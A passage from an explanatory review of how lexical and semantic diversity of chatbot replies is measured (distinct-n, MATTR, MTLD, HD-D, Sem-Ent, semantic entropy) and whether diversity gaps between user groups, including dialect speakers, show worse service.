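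The paper is consistent about Twitter, the source of the 2019 fairness study's training data. Liu, Sabour and colleagues found that the score falls there as replies get longer, and they call it unfair to use the score against systems that write longer replies. They suggest that Twitter's length limit makes people pack more into fewer words, although any text would show some decline.

### Other ways to produce a false gap

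Unequal numbers of replies have the same effect as unequal lengths. If the system in the first example wrote 2,000 nine-word replies to one group and 1,000 to the other, expected distinct-1 would be 0.755 for the first group, 13 per cent lower than the 0.866 for the second. Dang and Verma (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Framework to Capture Vocabulary Quality in NLP*, show the same rapid decline in books in several languages as the token count rises. The 2019 study avoided this problem because it used equal numbers of replies. A study of real conversation logs might not, and the bias would then make the minority look better served because it had sent fewer messages.

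The prompts may also differ in variety. If one group mostly asks about homework and the other asks about everything from tax to gardening, a good system's replies to the first group should be less varied. Pairing the messages is meant to prevent this, but it can fail if the word list maps several words in one column to the same word in the other. Some messages that differed in one version then become identical in the other, and a retrieval model will give them identical replies. Computing the same diversity score on the two sets of prompts is an easy way to detect this.

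Spelling can raise or lower the diversity score. If a system imitates its user and writes "dis" in some replies and "this" in others, one word counts as two types and the score rises. If the system's vocabulary lacks "dis", it may map every unfamiliar spelling to the same unknown word and lose the differences between messages. The replies may then really be more alike, but any other unfamiliar spelling would have the same effect.

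How a program splits text into tokens matters for similar reasons. A common tokeniser splits "don't" into "do" and "n't" but leaves "dont" whole, so each "don't" adds an extra token, usually one that has occurred before. Subword tokenisers may split a rare spelling into three or four pieces. Bestgen (2024) notes in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* that researchers don't agree on what a type is. Some count each spelling as a separate type, while others count "is" and "was" as the same type. A gap that disappears under another reasonable tokeniser is not good evidence of anything about the groups.

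With current chatbots, refusals and stock safety messages may matter more than any of these. If the same 30-word refusal replaces 50 of the 1,000 nine-word replies to one group in the earlier example, those 50 messages add 1,500 tokens but at most 30 types. Distinct-1 falls from 0.866 to about 0.744, a 14 per cent drop, although the system refused only one request in twenty and its other 950 replies are as varied as before. Refusing one group more often may well be unfair, and more clearly so than repeating words, but a study should then report the refusal rate, along with the diversity gap among the remaining replies.

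### Windows, segments and samples

Linguists have tried to fix the length problem by scoring every text on stretches of a standard size. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) slides a window of w tokens along a text, one token at a time, and averages the ratios. If Nᵢ is the number of types in window i, then

MATTR = (N₁ + N₂ + … ) / (w × (C − w + 1)),

where C − w + 1 is the number of windows. Researchers usually set w to 50. Longer texts supply more windows, but each window has the same length.

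Word order affects the moving average type-token ratio, even when the words themselves stay the same. Bestgen's *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* illustrates this with a text of one *a* and four *r*s and a window of three. The order *arrrr* scores 0.44 and *rrarr* scores 0.67, because a word in the middle falls into more windows than a word at either end. In a text of 200 tokens with 48 words that occur only once, moving those words changed the score from 0.10 to 0.34.

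Most chatbot replies are shorter than 50 words, so they do not fill one window. Shrinking the window to fit each reply brings back the ordinary ratio, which depends on length. Joining the replies into one long text gives plenty of windows, but replies to unrelated messages have no natural order. If "I don't know" comes up once every sixty words, no window contains it twice, so the measure doesn't detect the kind of repetition that made researchers interested in diversity scores.

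The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) uses stretches of varying length instead. It divides a text into segments, ending each one when the type-token ratio drops below 0.72, then repeats the process from the end of the text backwards. The score is the average segment length, so a higher score means that the text goes on longer before it becomes repetitive. The last segment rarely reaches 0.72, so the method estimates the length at which it would have.

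For a short reply, that estimate is the whole score. A twelve-word reply with one repeated word has a ratio of 11/12. The ratio has fallen (1 − 11/12)/(1 − 0.72), or about 30 per cent, of the way from 1 to 0.72, so the score is 12/0.30, or about 40. A second repeated word reduces the score to about 20. With no repeated word, the calculation divides by zero. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots that play patients with depression, avoids the problem by joining all the patient's messages in a conversation. That suits a study of how varied one patient's speech is, but not one in which each user receives a single reply. Dang and Verma found that length also affects MTLD in long texts, with scores rising slightly with the length of a book.

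Bestgen (2024) compared ten measures on essays by language learners and recommends a third approach, HD-D, which is the average type-token ratio of all the samples of m tokens that one could draw from a text. A type that occurs f times among C tokens turns up in such a sample with probability

1 − (C − f choose m) / (C choose m),

where "C choose m" is the number of ways to pick m tokens out of C. Adding these probabilities over all types gives the expected number of types, and dividing by m gives the score. On a scale where 1 means that length makes no difference, HD-D reached at least 0.9993 in six of eight comparisons. The samples must not contain the same token twice. A related measure that allowed this did badly, because short texts produced more accidental repeats.

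HD-D still requires choosing a sample size, m, and that choice can reverse a ranking. For example, one text of 100 tokens might contain one word fifty times and fifty others once each, while another contains twenty-five words four times each. A sample of two tokens contains two different words 75 per cent of the time in the first text and 97 per cent in the second, so the second looks more diverse. At the full 100 tokens, the first looks more diverse, with fifty-one types against twenty-five. Small samples mostly reflect the common words, and large ones give more weight to the rare words. Bestgen found such reversals among the real essays with every measure of this kind. A researcher who reports a diversity gap between groups should therefore compute it at several sample sizes.

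### A test for a diversity gap

A permutation test would have suited the 2019 study, and it can also account for length if it compares equal-sized samples of whole replies. Sampling single words, as HD-D does, would break up bigrams and stock phrases. The following version suits parallel context pairs with one reply to each message.

1. Choose a number of tokens, the budget, that either group's replies can fill even when half of the pairs are left out.
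2. Put each group's replies in random order and add whole replies to its pool until the next one would exceed the budget. Score both pools. Repeat this several dozen times and average the scores. The gap is the difference between the two averages.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, and if it lands heads, swap the two replies between the groups. Compute the gap again as in step 2.
4. Repeat step 3 another 998 times. If k of the 999 shuffled gaps are at least as far from zero as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000.
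5. For an interval, pick half of the pairs at random, compute the gap for those, and repeat many times. Then report the real gap plus or minus about two standard deviations of these half-sample gaps.

Step 5 works because gaps vary about as much across random halves of a data set as they would across fresh data sets of the full size. The more familiar method, the bootstrap, draws pairs with replacement, so some replies would enter a pool more than once, adding tokens but no new types.

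Three invented pairs of replies illustrate the shuffling. The first group receives "Cooking with friends", "Long but productive" and "Rain until noon". The second group receives, in the same order, "I don't know", "I don't know" and "I don't care". Each reply has three words, so the two pools already have the same number of words. The table gives distinct-1.

| Pair swapped | First group | Second group | Gap |
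|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9/9 | 4/9 | 0.56 |
| First | 9/9 | 7/9 | 0.22 |
| Second | 9/9 | 7/9 | 0.22 |
| Third | 9/9 | 6/9 | 0.33 |

The other four combinations of swaps give the same gaps in the opposite direction. Two of the eight gaps are as far from zero as the real one, so the p-value is 0.25. Three pairs can never give a lower p-value, however large the gap is. With ten pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.002.

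Matching the token budgets removes most, but not all, of the effect of length. The same number of tokens contains more short replies than long ones, and replies tend to begin alike, for example with "I" or "That's". A group that receives short replies therefore gets more repeated openings. Repeating the test on pairs whose two replies have nearly the same length would show whether this matters.

If the test rejects chance as an explanation, then changing the group words changed the replies in a consistent direction, at least for this model, these messages and this measure. A retrieval model always gives the same reply to the same message, so a single changed reply proves that the words make a difference, and the test is needed only to check whether the changes have a consistent direction.

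Rejecting the null hypothesis does not show what caused the gap. Shuffling does not rule out garbled grammar, rare spellings or refusals, because each is tied to one version of the message. Changing one at a time, for instance by removing the refusals, would separate their effects. A low p-value also does not mean that the gap is large, because with 300,000 pairs the test could detect a difference in wording that no user would notice.

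When the test does not reject the null hypothesis, the confidence interval matters more than the p-value. An interval from −1 to +1 per cent means the two groups receive almost equally varied wording on this measure, while one from −20 to +20 per cent means the study had too few pairs to tell whether they do.

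## Whether varied wording means varied content

A diversity gap that is significant under the permutation test is still only a gap in wording. The argument about bored users also requires a difference in meaning, since the same idea in new words can be just as boring. Lexical diversity is variety of wording, and semantic diversity is variety of meaning. Researchers sometimes use a model's uncertainty about its next word as a proxy for either. The three often rise and fall together, but each can change without the others.

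### Four ways of not knowing

Suppose someone asks two chatbots "Who broke the window?" four times each. One replies "I don't know", "Beats me, sorry", "Haven't a clue" and "Couldn't tell you". The other replies "I did it", "You did it", "She did it" and "Nobody did it".

| | "Don't know" set | "Did it" set |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 12 | 12 |
| Types | 12 | 6 |
| Distinct-1 | 12/12 = 1 | 6/12 = 0.5 |
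| Distinct-2 | 8/8 = 1 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Different answers | 1 | 4 |

The set with one answer gets the highest possible score, and the set with four answers gets a much lower one. EAD ranks them in the same order because they are equally long. A chatbot that learned a dozen ways to say "I don't know" would score higher on distinct-n, but its responses would be just as dull.

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether diversity measures distinguish varied content from varied wording. They asked crowdworkers to write five replies to a message that differed as much as possible in content, then to rephrase one of those replies five times. A measure of semantic diversity should score the first set higher. For replies to Reddit comments, distinct-n scores correlated at 0.34 with the type of set, and ratings by other crowdworkers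 correlated at 0.63. With the best cut-off, distinct-n sorted 67 per cent of the sets correctly, compared with 81 per cent for the human ratings and 50 per cent for guessing.

This was a hard test for distinct-n because the writers were told to vary their wording in both kinds of set. Ordinary text is an easier test. Tevet and Berant note that it is almost impossible to vary content without changing the words, so a low distinct-n score is some evidence of repeated content.

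Distinct-n did much better when Tevet and Berant varied temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. Its correlation with temperature was 0.89 for dialogue, higher than the 0.81 for human ratings. They take this as a hint that temperature mostly changes the wording of a model's responses and has less effect on their content.

### Comparing replies in pairs

One way to estimate semantic diversity is to measure how similar the replies are to each other. A language model such as Sentence-BERT converts each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and its training gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is usually the cosine of the angle between them,

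sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The diversity of k replies is the average similarity over all k(k − 1)/2 pairs, with a minus sign so that a higher score means more variety.

If all six pairs of replies in the "don't know" set had a similarity of 0.8 and all six in the "did it" set had 0.5, the scores would be −0.8 and −0.5, correctly ranking the "did it" set as more diverse. A real embedding model might get the order wrong. "I did it" and "You did it" share two of their three words, so a model could place them close together even though the person blamed is different. On Tevet and Berant's Reddit replies, the Sentence-BERT measure had a correlation of 0.59, well above distinct-n and slightly below the human ratings.

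Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compared twelve diversity measures on sets of four sentences, each set written from the same few given words. GPT-4o judged which of two sets was more diverse. On sentences by GPT-4-turbo, distinct-4 agreed with GPT-4o in 64 per cent of cases and the best embedding measure in 81 per cent. GPT-4o itself agreed with trained human annotators only 81 per cent of the time. The advantage of embeddings was smaller when the texts explained why a statement makes no sense, with agreement of 74 per cent for distinct-4 and 77 per cent for the best embedding measure.

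Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the words of each sentence. Distinct-4 rose from 93.0 to 99.9 per cent, because shuffling breaks up the phrases that sentences share. Embeddings have a similar weakness, as the pairwise score rose from 26.8 to 42.0 when GPT-4-turbo wrote grammatical nonsense instead of sensible sentences.

### Counting kinds of reply

*Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (Han, Kim and Chang, 2022) proposed Sem-Ent (semantic entropy), a measure of semantic diversity in dialogue computed in four steps.

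1. A language model converts every reply in a set of training conversations into an embedding.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts these embeddings into k groups. Han and colleagues use 20.
3. The system under test writes one reply to each message in a test set, and the algorithm assigns each reply to a cluster.
4. If p(j) is the share of replies in cluster j, the score is −Σ p(j) log p(j).

The score is zero if every reply falls into one cluster, and log 20, or about 3.0, if they are spread evenly over all twenty. It depends on how evenly the replies are spread as well as on the number of clusters. Ten replies split five and five between two clusters score 0.69, while a split of nine and one scores 0.33. In one experiment, a standard chatbot scored 2.55, the same as if it had spread its replies evenly over about 13 clusters. Training that gave more weight to rare kinds of reply raised the score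 to 2.78, equivalent to about 16 clusters.

Estève and colleagues' survey divides diversity into three parts: how many categories there are, how evenly items are spread over them, and how different the categories are from each other. Sem-Ent reflects the number and the evenness, while pairwise similarity reflects the differences. Distinct-n fits none of the three well, because it can fall while the number of different n-grams stays the same.

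Sem-Ent measures variety across replies to many messages, as distinct-n did in the 2019 fairness study. The pairwise tests above used several replies to the same message.

The test of Sem-Ent against human judgment combined two dialogue models with four ways of choosing words, which gave eight settings. For each of the 28 pairs of settings, 25 annotations compared the two sets of replies to ten messages and recorded which set was more diverse and which was more interesting. A statistical model turned these comparisons into one score per setting. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each measure with those scores. Entropy-n is the entropy of the n-grams, so it depends only on wording.

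| Measure | Rated diversity | Rated interest |
|---|---|---|
| Sem-Ent | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Entropy-2 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Entropy-3 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Entropy-4 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Distinct-3 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Sem-Ent correlates best with rated diversity, but the comparison covers only eight settings. The standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its correlation runs from about 0.25 to 0.96, and the one for distinct-3 from −0.47 to 0.85. Entropy-3 also does far better than Entropy-2 and Entropy-4, although all three are nearly the same measure, so chance probably has a large effect on the exact figures.

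The clusters are also a rough guide to meaning. One contains "You're welcome", "Bye" and "What's up?", which have little in common except that they are short and could appear in any conversation. Another contains a remark about driving licences and an explanation of how to vacuum a room. The clusters seem to separate stock phrases from specific replies at least as much as they separate topics. That may be useful for detecting a dull chatbot and would help explain the correlation with interest, but all eight replies about the window could easily fall into one cluster. Sem-Ent also ignores whether a reply fits the message, so Han and colleagues advise using it with a measure of coherence.

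### Uncertainty about the next word

Before a language model writes each word, it gives every possible next word a probability. The entropy of these probabilities is high when many words are about equally likely. If a model asked for the capital of France is equally likely to answer "Paris" or "It's Paris", the entropy for its first word is 0.69, even though both answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) warns that uncertainty over tokens mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning.

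*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) separates varied wording from varied content by sampling several answers to one question and grouping those that imply each other. It then adds up the probabilities in each group and takes the entropy of the totals. "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group, so the entropy is zero. If the four replies in each window set are equally likely, the "don't know" set also scores zero and the "did it" set scores log 4, or 1.39, which reverses the ranking by distinct-n.

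A model that is uncertain about the next word can also write uniform text, as in the earlier example of the fifty ages, where the most likely reply was "I don't know". Next-word uncertainty therefore can't replace measuring the replies themselves. Studies of how models describe different groups have found that next-word uncertainty and sentence similarity can give conflicting results.

A model's surprisal at a reply is more informative when the other replies are in its context, because a repeated idea should then be easier to predict. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) builds a measure on this principle and tests it on sets of sentence completions from Tevet and Berant's data. The measure had a correlation of 0.73 with the human labels, compared with 0.80 for Sentence-BERT.

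### What the raters of EAD judged

Liu, Sabour and colleagues also checked EAD against human ratings. Crowdworkers rated 100 sets of 15 replies from each of ten methods of training a dialogue system. On everyday conversations, the Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.67 for distinct-1 and 0.70 for EAD. On film subtitles, it was 0.56 for distinct-1 and 0.60 for EAD.

The instructions explained lexical diversity as the use of many different words and told raters to allow for length instead of simply counting words. The raters were therefore estimating roughly what EAD calculates. Their agreement with EAD supports it as a measure of wording, but not of varied content or good replies.

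EAD's improvement over distinct-1 is slight, even as evidence about wording. One method, AdaLabel, scored far higher than the others on everyday conversations, both in the ratings and on the two automatic measures. Without AdaLabel, the correlations with the ratings for those conversations fall to about 0.34 for distinct-1 and 0.40 for EAD.

Human ratings of diversity can also partly reflect quality. In pilot experiments, Tevet and Berant found that people gave low diversity scores to varied but poor replies, so in the main study they had raters judge quality first and then told them to ignore it when rating diversity. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests the same explanation for why one method's stories did worse on diversity with human raters than with an automatic score. A measure's scores can therefore match human diversity ratings partly because both are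 higher for better text.

### Rich vocabulary in repetitive writing

In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) studied the stiff, repetitive prose that readers call "AI slop". They had eighteen models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, write emails, essays, social posts and workplace messages, with up to ten answers to each of 112 tasks. They considered treating low lexical diversity as a sign of slop and measured it with MTLD, the average length of text before the vocabulary becomes repetitive. They dropped the idea because every model scored higher than the human writing in every domain, a total of 72 comparisons.

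Length may explain some of this, because many of the human social posts and chat messages were very short. The human texts were also not answers to the same tasks. The emails are the fairest comparison because their lengths were similar. The models scored between 107 and 150 on emails, and the human emails scored 101.5.

Yet the models repeated themselves a great deal. Mistral Large was in the middle of the group on MTLD but had by far the most repetitive openings. Judging from its published score, about 92 per cent of its answers to an average task began with the same five words, compared with about 54 per cent for the median model. Removing greetings hardly changed its score. Mistral Large could be average on MTLD and still repeat its openings because MTLD measured repetition within a single answer, while the test of openings compared ten answers to the same task.

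A high lexical diversity score is weak evidence of good writing. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers on six aspects of lexical diversity. The models differed from the people on all six, and the newer models differed most. Among the human writers, lexical diversity did not differ by level of education, or between native and non-native speakers of English. If lexical diversity does not distinguish those groups, a small difference between two pools of chatbot replies is unlikely to show that one is better written.

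Training a model for varied wording can even make its answers less accurate. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares a reward for distinct four-word sequences with a reward for differences in meaning. Language models judged the results to be similar in quality, but the reward for wording produced much less variety of meaning. In competition mathematics, it also led to fewer correct first answers than training with no diversity reward. The study measured variety of meaning with a score called "Distinct", which is easily confused with distinct-n. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that this score comes from a classifier that checks for differences in meaning.

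Low scores need the same caution. The "did it" set scores badly because its replies share a plain sentence pattern, yet it contains four times as many answers as the set with the perfect score. A researcher has to read some of the replies, or at least add a semantic measure, before treating a low score as a sign that they are dull.

### ChatGPT in eleven roles

In a 2024 study of ChatGPT, Martínez and colleagues compared lexical diversity across demographic roles. They told the model to answer as a five-year-old child, as a young, elderly, affluent or lower-class adult of either sex, or as an erudite person with a rich vocabulary. A default with no role brought the total to eleven conditions. GPT-3.5 answered about 500 prompts in each role, and GPT-4 answered 175 of them.

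The study used four measures meant to allow for answer length. Two, including Guiraud's index, pooled all the answers in a category, and two, MATTR and MTLD, scored each answer separately before averaging. The child role scored lower on all four. The erudite role scored higher only on the pooled measures, so its answers used a wider range of words overall, but individual answers were not noticeably more varied. Differences between the other roles were small and had no clear pattern. The averages had margins of error below 1 per cent for MATTR and below 5 per cent for MTLD, so the study could have missed a difference of a few per cent on MTLD.

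Martínez and colleagues saw no reason for concern about gender bias in ChatGPT's lexical diversity. When they repeated the test on two small open models, Llama 3 8B again scored lower for the child role, but Mistral 7B showed no significant variation. The lower score for the child role, the one clear gap, is hardly unfair, since most people would want a model imitating a five-year-old to use a simpler vocabulary.

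All of these models are old now, and the test covers only how they write when imitating a group, so it does not show how ChatGPT writes to women or about them. It also does not measure whether the content varies. ChatGPT could use as many different words when speaking as an elderly woman as when speaking as an elderly man, and still make every elderly woman talk about her grandchildren.

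## Whether less varied replies mean worse service

Suppose a gap between two user groups passes every check so far. It is larger than chance would produce, reply length does not explain it, and the replies to one group repeat the same content as well as the same words. Liu and colleagues would conclude that the system serves that group worse, because dull replies bore people. A stronger version of their argument does not depend on boredom:

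1. Varied replies serve users better than uniform ones.
2. The diversity score tracks the variety that users value.
3. The two groups bring comparable requests.
4. Nothing else about the replies makes up for the missing variety.
5. So the system serves the lower-scoring group worse.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. A careful researcher can address the choice of score, the requests and the other properties of the replies. The claim that variety is good for users is harder to establish because it is true only for some requests.

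### Why variety might help

The best argument for varying replies between people is that each reply should fit its recipient. People write different things, so a system that responds to what each person wrote will produce varied replies. A system that tells everyone "I don't know" ignores most of what they said. Dhingra similarly argues that in open-ended conversation, replies should differ between users, who want different things, but stay consistent with each user's preferences. If replies to women are more alike than replies to men, the system may be adapting less to individual women.

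However, varied replies do not necessarily suit the messages they answer. A program could answer 300,000 messages with random picks from the 500,000 stored replies of the 2019 retrieval model. By the formula for the expected number of types, it would send about 226,000 different replies. Its diversity score would be high, but hardly any of the replies would suit the messages.

Within a single conversation, users do see the repetition. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, studied ten tactics that people use to support someone in distress, such as asking a question, validating a feeling or giving advice. They measured how "sticky" each tactic T is, meaning the probability that it reappears in the next turn:

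P(T in turn t | T in turn t − 1).

The average was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for three language models that are now old. This is partly because the models gave advice in 64 to 89 per cent of their turns, and such a common tactic will often recur. But the models were also much more likely to use a tactic if they had just used it, while the human supporters showed little of this tendency.

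In 69 of the conversations, users rated the chatbot on four statements. They tended to be less willing to use it again when its tactics were stickier (correlation −0.287, p = 0.017). The correlations with feeling successful, feeling engaged and having a positive interaction were also negative, but weaker and not significant.

This is probably the most direct evidence that repetitive replies put users off, but it is weak. Zhan and colleagues compared two measures of repetition with four ratings, making eight tests. None had a p-value below about 0.006, the threshold that a standard correction for eight tests would require. It is also unclear whether repetition caused the dissatisfaction. Someone who returns to the same complaint in every message may get the same advice each time, and may leave unhappy because of the complaint.

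*Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Administration of the Same Questionnaire* (2023) reports an experiment comparing a chatbot that asked its questions in fixed wording with two versions that varied the wording, each with 35 users. Users completed 9.9 interactions on average with the fixed wording, and 11.3 and 10.8 with the varied versions. In the fixed-wording group, 28 people met the required minimum, compared with 34 and 31 in the other two. Both results favour varied wording, but neither is statistically significant.

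### Story ideas and drug doses

Even a firm result about emotional support would not apply to every kind of request. In Dhingra's framework, the value of variation depends on what the task is for. Each word in the title *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* stands for one combination of task and variation.

| Purpose of the task | Variation in content | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and engagement | High variation is creative | Magic |
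| Factual correctness | High variation means errors | Madness |
| Safety | Low variation means reliable behaviour | Heaven |
| Fair representation | Low variation means stereotyping or erasure | Sin |

Whether less varied replies mean worse service depends on the request. If ten people ask a chatbot for a ghost story idea and all get the same one about a lighthouse keeper, it has served them worse than if it had given them ten different ideas. But if ten people ask for the maximum daily dose of the same painkiller for a healthy adult and get ten different figures, at least nine of them have the wrong one. In general, if the answers to such a question are spread evenly over k figures, at most one answer in k can be right. All ten people can get the right dose only if they get the same answer, though that answer may also be wrong.

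Dhingra notes that factual tasks tolerate variation in expression but penalise variation in meaning. A reply can word a dose freely, for example, as long as the dose itself stays the same. Distinct-n is poorly suited to distinguishing these two kinds of variation. "No more than four tablets" and "no more than eight tablets" share four of their five words, so the score barely reflects a difference that could put someone in hospital.

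Many requests need replies that vary in some parts and stay the same in others. Dhingra's example is "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" A good system would give everyone the same facts about drug interactions and safe doses, but offer a range of treatments. A single diversity score for the whole reply combines variation in both parts.

The framework classifies tasks by what researchers want from them, not by measured user preferences. It also has exceptions. For example, it counts recommendations among the tasks where variety is useful, but a person who asks for vegetarian restaurants does not want a steakhouse on the list. Still, the ghost story and painkiller examples are enough to show that varied replies are not better in general.

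### When the more varied answers are the worse ones

Like the painkiller question, the income predictions that Zhong and colleagues studied have right answers. The table sums the figures for men and women, and sensitivity again means the entropy of the model's answers.

| Style assigned to | Accuracy, income | Sensitivity, income | Sensitivity, open-ended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
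| White men | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Black women | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Black men | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The income predictions for Black women varied most and were the least accurate, so greater variety was not a sign of better service there. The link between more variety and lower accuracy is weaker among the other three groups, since the predictions for White women varied least but were less accurate than those for Black men. Neither accuracy nor quality was measured for the open-ended text, so the extra variation there could be good or bad.

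These figures warrant caution. All four accuracies are multiples of 0.05, as they would be in a test with only 20 cases, and they are reported without margins of error. Llama 2 simulated each group's phrasing, so the results show how one language model responded to another's imitation of how Black women write.

### Whether the score finds the variety that matters

Distinct-n catches extreme cases. If four stock sentences make up a third of a chatbot's replies, as in Li and colleagues' subtitle test, the score will be low and users will probably notice the repetition. It is much less reliable for ordinary differences in content. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) reports a correlation close to zero between distinct-n and human judgments of diversity.

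In emotional support, replies can differ in wording but repeat the same tactic. "Have you tried yoga?" and "A short walk might help" have no words in common, but both are advice, which may not help a person who wanted someone to listen. Zhan and colleagues found that consecutive turns by language models shared more word pairs than consecutive turns by people, while BERTScore, which estimates similarity of meaning from embeddings, was nearly the same for both. Neither measure shows whether a chatbot keeps using the same tactic. When the researchers trained small models, rewarding varied tokens did little to vary the tactics, while rewarding a change of tactic reduced stickiness, the tendency to repeat tactics, by 26 per cent in the larger model.

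### Comparable requests

Requests from two groups are most clearly comparable in parallel context pairs, because the researcher sends the same request for each group. Eloundou and colleagues used realistic requests by sending real users' messages to ChatGPT under different names. However, such a test only shows how the system would respond if the groups asked for the same things in the same way.

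Less varied replies to a group may not mean worse service, because the group's requests can leave less room for variety. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) reviews evidence that people use language models differently depending on gender, age and education, and that men report using them more often than women do. In *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation* (2023), creative writers rated how much variety different conversations allow in the next reply. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with one measure of how varied the replies in an existing collection were. A good system should give less varied replies to a group that sends more messages with few suitable answers.

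Zhong and colleagues offer a way to keep the variety of the requests apart from the variety of the answers. Let X be the prompt, Ŷ the answer, t the task and g the group. Then

H(X, Ŷ | t, g) = H(X | t, g) + H(Ŷ | X, t, g),

where H is entropy. The first term on the right is the variety in how members of the group phrase the same question, and the second is the variety of the model's answers to a given phrasing. Only the second is entirely the system's doing. A distinct-n score for a pool of real conversations reflects both.

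The second term can also miss unequal service, because it is zero for any system that always gives the same reply to the same prompt, even if that reply is helpful for one group and useless for another.

Pairing can also fail when the two versions differ in more than the group signal. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined a data set of tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard American English. The workers had instructions to correct punctuation and spell out acronyms, but many also removed swear words that they should have kept. In more than 10 per cent of the pairs, the original contained more swearing than the rewrite, so a chatbot that answered the original more curtly might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

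### Measuring the service itself

Lack of variety would matter most if the replies were otherwise equally good. If two groups get equally accurate, clear and polite ideas for a birthday present, but the system keeps suggesting scented candles to one of them, that group seems clearly worse off. But researchers can only know that the replies are otherwise equal by measuring those other properties, as several studies of dialect and identity have done.

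In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models the same questions in standard American English and in African American English. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 71.1 per cent on social science and from 82.1 to 74.5 per cent on science and technology. A language model had converted the questions using eleven grammatical features of the dialect. When the researchers had the questions converted back, they measured 93.7 per cent semantic equivalence. If this means 6.3 per cent of the questions changed meaning, conversion errors could explain most of GPT-4's drop on science and technology, but less than half of its drop on social science.

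The researchers also asked 100 questions ten times each and measured the entropy of the answers.

| Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, African American English | Entropy, standard | Entropy, African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 1.24 |
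| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.09 |

In all seven models, the answers to the African American English prompts were more varied and less accurate. This is better evidence than the income study that more varied replies don't always mean better service, because the result holds across all the models and native speakers rated the converted sentences about 8 out of 10 for realism.

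The explanations also became easier to read. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means easier, GPT-4's explanations rose from 40.5 to 48.5, and the other models' scores also rose. Zhou and colleagues suspect oversimplification. That is plausible, but some readers might prefer the simpler explanation, and we can't tell from a readability score whether a simpler text has lost anything important.

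A chatbot can serve some groups worse than others even when its replies to a repeated prompt vary equally for every group. Harvey and colleagues tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 prompts in six varieties of English. Rufus gave the same reply whenever they repeated a prompt, so the diversity gap was zero on that measure. But it was wrong significantly more often when the prompts were in African American, Indian or Singaporean English than when they were in standard American English.

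Much of the trouble came from leaving out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. When prompts about a specific product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus was wrong for 6 of 108. When they omitted it, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases. A list of other jackets may well contain more different words than a washing instruction, so the failures could easily have scored higher on distinct-n.

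Harvey and colleagues used a rule-based program to produce the dialects. They advise against using language models for this because language models exaggerate dialect features, a criticism that applies to how Zhong and colleagues simulated their groups. They also caution that their own results show bias against text in a dialect, not necessarily against the people who speak it.

What counts as good service also depends on the chatbot. Harvey and colleagues point out that declining to answer a direct question is bad in a shopping assistant but can be good in a tutor that should let pupils work out the answer. Under their framework, auditors therefore define quality for the specific chatbot before comparing dialects.

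Stating an identity may also get a user less accurate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer the same factual questions for users who introduced themselves with one of 18 identities, such as a Hindu, a teenager or someone with a PhD. Accuracy differed by up to 3.8 per cent between identities. They also trained a classifier to tell true from false answers using the model's internal activity, and it did about equally well for every identity. The model seems to have had the same knowledge available in each case but used it differently.

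To compare models, they average how far the score for each identity lies from the overall mean:

PB = (1/|I|) Σ |sᵢ − s̄|,

where I is the set of identities, sᵢ is the score for identity i and s̄ is the mean. On a test of general knowledge, the average distance was 4.5 for one model and about 0.4 and 0.5 for two others. These tests compare correct answers with correct answers, so a difference is much easier to interpret than a difference in distinct-n.

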